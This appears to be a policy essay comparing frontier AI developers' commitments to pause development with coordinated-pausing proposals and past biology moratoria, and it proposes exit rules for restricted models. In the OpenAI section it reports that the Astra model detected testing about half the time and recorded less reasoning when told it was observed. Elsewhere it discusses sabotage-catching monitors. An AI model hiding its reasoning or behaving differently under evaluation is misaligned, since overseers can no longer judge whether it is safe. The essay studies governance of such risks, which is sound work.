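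In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause regardless of what others did. The reason given in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, those others would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* treated the change as the end of the company's core commitment, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers consider the commitment broken. Anthropic's argument about rivals is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when the company made the promise.

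Anthropic now commits itself to delaying in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model:

- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

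Neither commitment applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is the most likely situation with leads of about three months. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. METR's October estimate of Anthropic's progress is very close to this line. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July. The July revision excludes cases where AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays level because something else is slowing it down.

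Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. If their case depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and a separate body of trustees must also approve. Outside evaluators can now work inside the company, but thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they don't get the full employee-like access Anthropic promised, because the company wants to protect its intellectual property.

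Anthropic is not publicly known to have stopped training under the 2023 promise. It delayed its next training run only after the promise was no longer in force. A company may therefore pause without having promised to, though it may also break a promise to pause.

### OpenAI's pause over Astra

OpenAI came closer to keeping its word. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model with a "Critical" capability during development as well as at release, and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" until it had them. The same revision let the company relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly announce the adjustment.

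Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its upcoming Astra model had Critical hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives this and the attack on Hugging Face as the reasons for the company's new precautions. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, while it secured its research environments and tried to break into them. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment.

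More testing made Astra look more dangerous. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that month despite the danger, at first to a limited set of users, because it believed its safeguards were strong enough.

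It is doubtful how much anyone knew about Astra's behaviour. 80,000 Hours reports that the model could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading that reasoning. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe.

The largest run was still on hold in mid-September, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described resuming frontier training with stronger defences. OpenAI has also been rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company says its new safeguards are tougher, but both OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten their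 rules just as their models approached the thresholds.

One of OpenAI's new rules is a good small-scale example of how to handle stopping and resuming. If the company's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, even without proof that something is wrong. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

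### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind promised in May 2024 that if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would pause deployment or development, or take other precautions. By September 2025 its framework relied mainly on a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, which the company's own governance bodies must approve before release. Large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research also requires an approved safety case. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google sped up its work on safeguards when Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed the early-warning threshold for cyberattacks in 2025.

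Meta said in February 2025 that it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, unless it could reduce the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", the commitment to stop would no longer apply if a rival had an equally capable model.

| Company | Trigger | Needed before going on | Who decides | Publicly known stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | A highly capable model, if Anthropic leads clearly or all its rivals are careful | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or precautions as good as its rivals' | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None under this rule |
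| OpenAI (2025) | A Critical capability | Safeguards in development and at release | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | Part of its training, August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | A critical capability level | An approved safety case | Company governance bodies | None |
| Meta (2025) | A model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe | Measures that reduce the risk | Senior managers | None |

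In every case, the company that wants to sell the model judges whether it can go ahead. Newman and colleagues argue that governments, academics and civil society should help set and oversee the thresholds, much as food and drug makers can't be the only judges of their products' safety.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose a scheme in which one developer's dangerous result stops the others too. It has five steps. Applied to project C, they would look like this:

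1. Evaluation. An auditor tests C on AI research tasks. Suppose it completes 30 per cent more of them than the comparison model, well over the limit of 10 per cent.
2. Individual pause. The company stops training and fine-tuning C, holds back C and similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Coordinated pause. The auditor notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models and hold back their own related research.
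4. Investigation. The company isolates C, guards its weights, finds out why it did so well, and adds safeguards.
5. Resumption. The developers restart once C and its safeguards pass a safety threshold.

Coordination makes a delay easier to justify under the break-even rule. With a 50 per cent chance that a rival cancelled the gain, postponing C for a year had to lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.60 percentage points, twice the estimated reduction of 0.3. If coordination cut that chance to 10 per cent, the threshold would fall to 0.33 points, and the decision would be close. The threshold for keeping C out of AI research while selling it to customers would fall from 0.15 to about 0.08 points.

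Alaga and Schuett suggest making the test for resuming harder than the test for stopping. Suppose a company may use C for AI research only if a monitor catches 95 per cent of planted sabotage attempts, and the auditor plants 200. A monitor that really catches 95 per cent will pass 58 per cent of the time, so a company that failed once could try again without improving the monitor. If resuming requires 98 per cent, the same monitor passes only about 3 per cent of the time, and the company has to improve it.

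The scheme can be voluntary, agreed by contract between developers, arranged through a shared auditor, or required by law. A company bound only by a contract could pay the penalty and carry on, and competition law is an obstacle here too. Alaga and Schuett think a shared auditor comes closest to being both useful and achievable, and that separate agreements with a third party might avoid the legal problem. The six companies that have agreed to hire outside auditors could start by choosing the same one. If each has its own, they will find it harder to agree on a threshold, and a company that is behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

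Applied literally to C, the scheme would stop more than it needs to. The developers would have to stop selling C and restrict similar models already on the market, although the main danger comes from using C inside the company. A narrower version could pause only the use of C and similar models for AI research. It would also have to define a "similar" model, which Alaga and Schuett leave open.

### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

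Biologists have twice stopped specific experiments while the rest of their field went on. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses into bacteria, which might then spread it. Berg's group also asked for caution in copying other animal DNA, but most of molecular biology was unaffected.

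The letter that called for the moratorium also called for an international meeting early the next year, where the moratorium could be reconsidered. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk. These included secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. A few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into formal rules in June 1976, with four levels of laboratory containment.

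During the seven-month stop, scientists mainly worked out how to contain the experiments. They learned little about how dangerous the experiments were until work resumed. In the late 1970s, researchers in a high-security laboratory put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. As such results came in, the institutes relaxed the rules. In 1982, American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

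### The virus-research pause

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Other research on these viruses could continue, including tests of natural strains. The pause stopped 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later made exceptions for ten of them.

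The government planned to lift the pause once it had a new policy, but didn't set a deadline. It commissioned a long study of risks and benefits, and in 2016 an advisory board concluded that only a small subset of these experiments was risky enough to need extra oversight. The pause ended in December 2017, after more than three years, when the health department adopted a review that such projects had to pass before they received money. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another pause on funding for dangerous research of this kind until officials had written a stricter policy.

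Both pauses ended when there was a procedure for telling the more dangerous experiments from the rest, not because someone had shown the experiments to be safe. This gives some support to a targeted limit on AI.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A frontier model's developer may discover a dangerous ability only after training, whereas a biologist can usually say before an experiment which virus it will alter and how.

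AI research is also funded differently. Most of the biologists depended on public grants, so the government could stop their work by withholding the money. Private investors fund the leading AI companies and expect a return. An AI company that paused for seven months could lose its whole lead, whereas a biologist who did so in 1974 lost some priority over colleagues.

AI is also harder to contain than bacteria. Nobody has found a model that is fully capable in the laboratory and useless outside it, which would be the equivalent of a weakened bacterium. Researchers could learn from the mouse experiment because bacteria behave the same whether or not they are being tested, but Astra's testers couldn't assume that about Astra.

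### Exit rules for projects B and C

Combining a condition with a review date is probably the best way to keep a delay from either lapsing or becoming permanent. For project C, the company could start using the model for AI research once 90 days had passed and an auditor had confirmed that the monitor caught 98 per cent of planted sabotage. It could begin with a small share of its research computing and expand every month if nothing went wrong, as biologists did when they resumed under strict containment.

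If C still hadn't passed after a year, the restriction would end unless a regulator renewed it and published the reasons. This default makes sure nobody forgets the restriction, but a slow or underfunded regulator could let a dangerous model through. Anyone who thinks C could set off runaway progress should prefer the opposite default, in which the restriction continues until the regulator lifts it.

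Wider release of project B should depend on defences. The company could give access only to vetted laboratories until DNA synthesis companies reliably refuse dangerous orders. An inspector could test this by sending them 200 disguised orders for harmless fragments that their screening ought to catch. Refusing orders only makes an attack harder, so for the most dangerous kinds of virus the company should also wait for a vaccine or treatment that works against the whole virus family.
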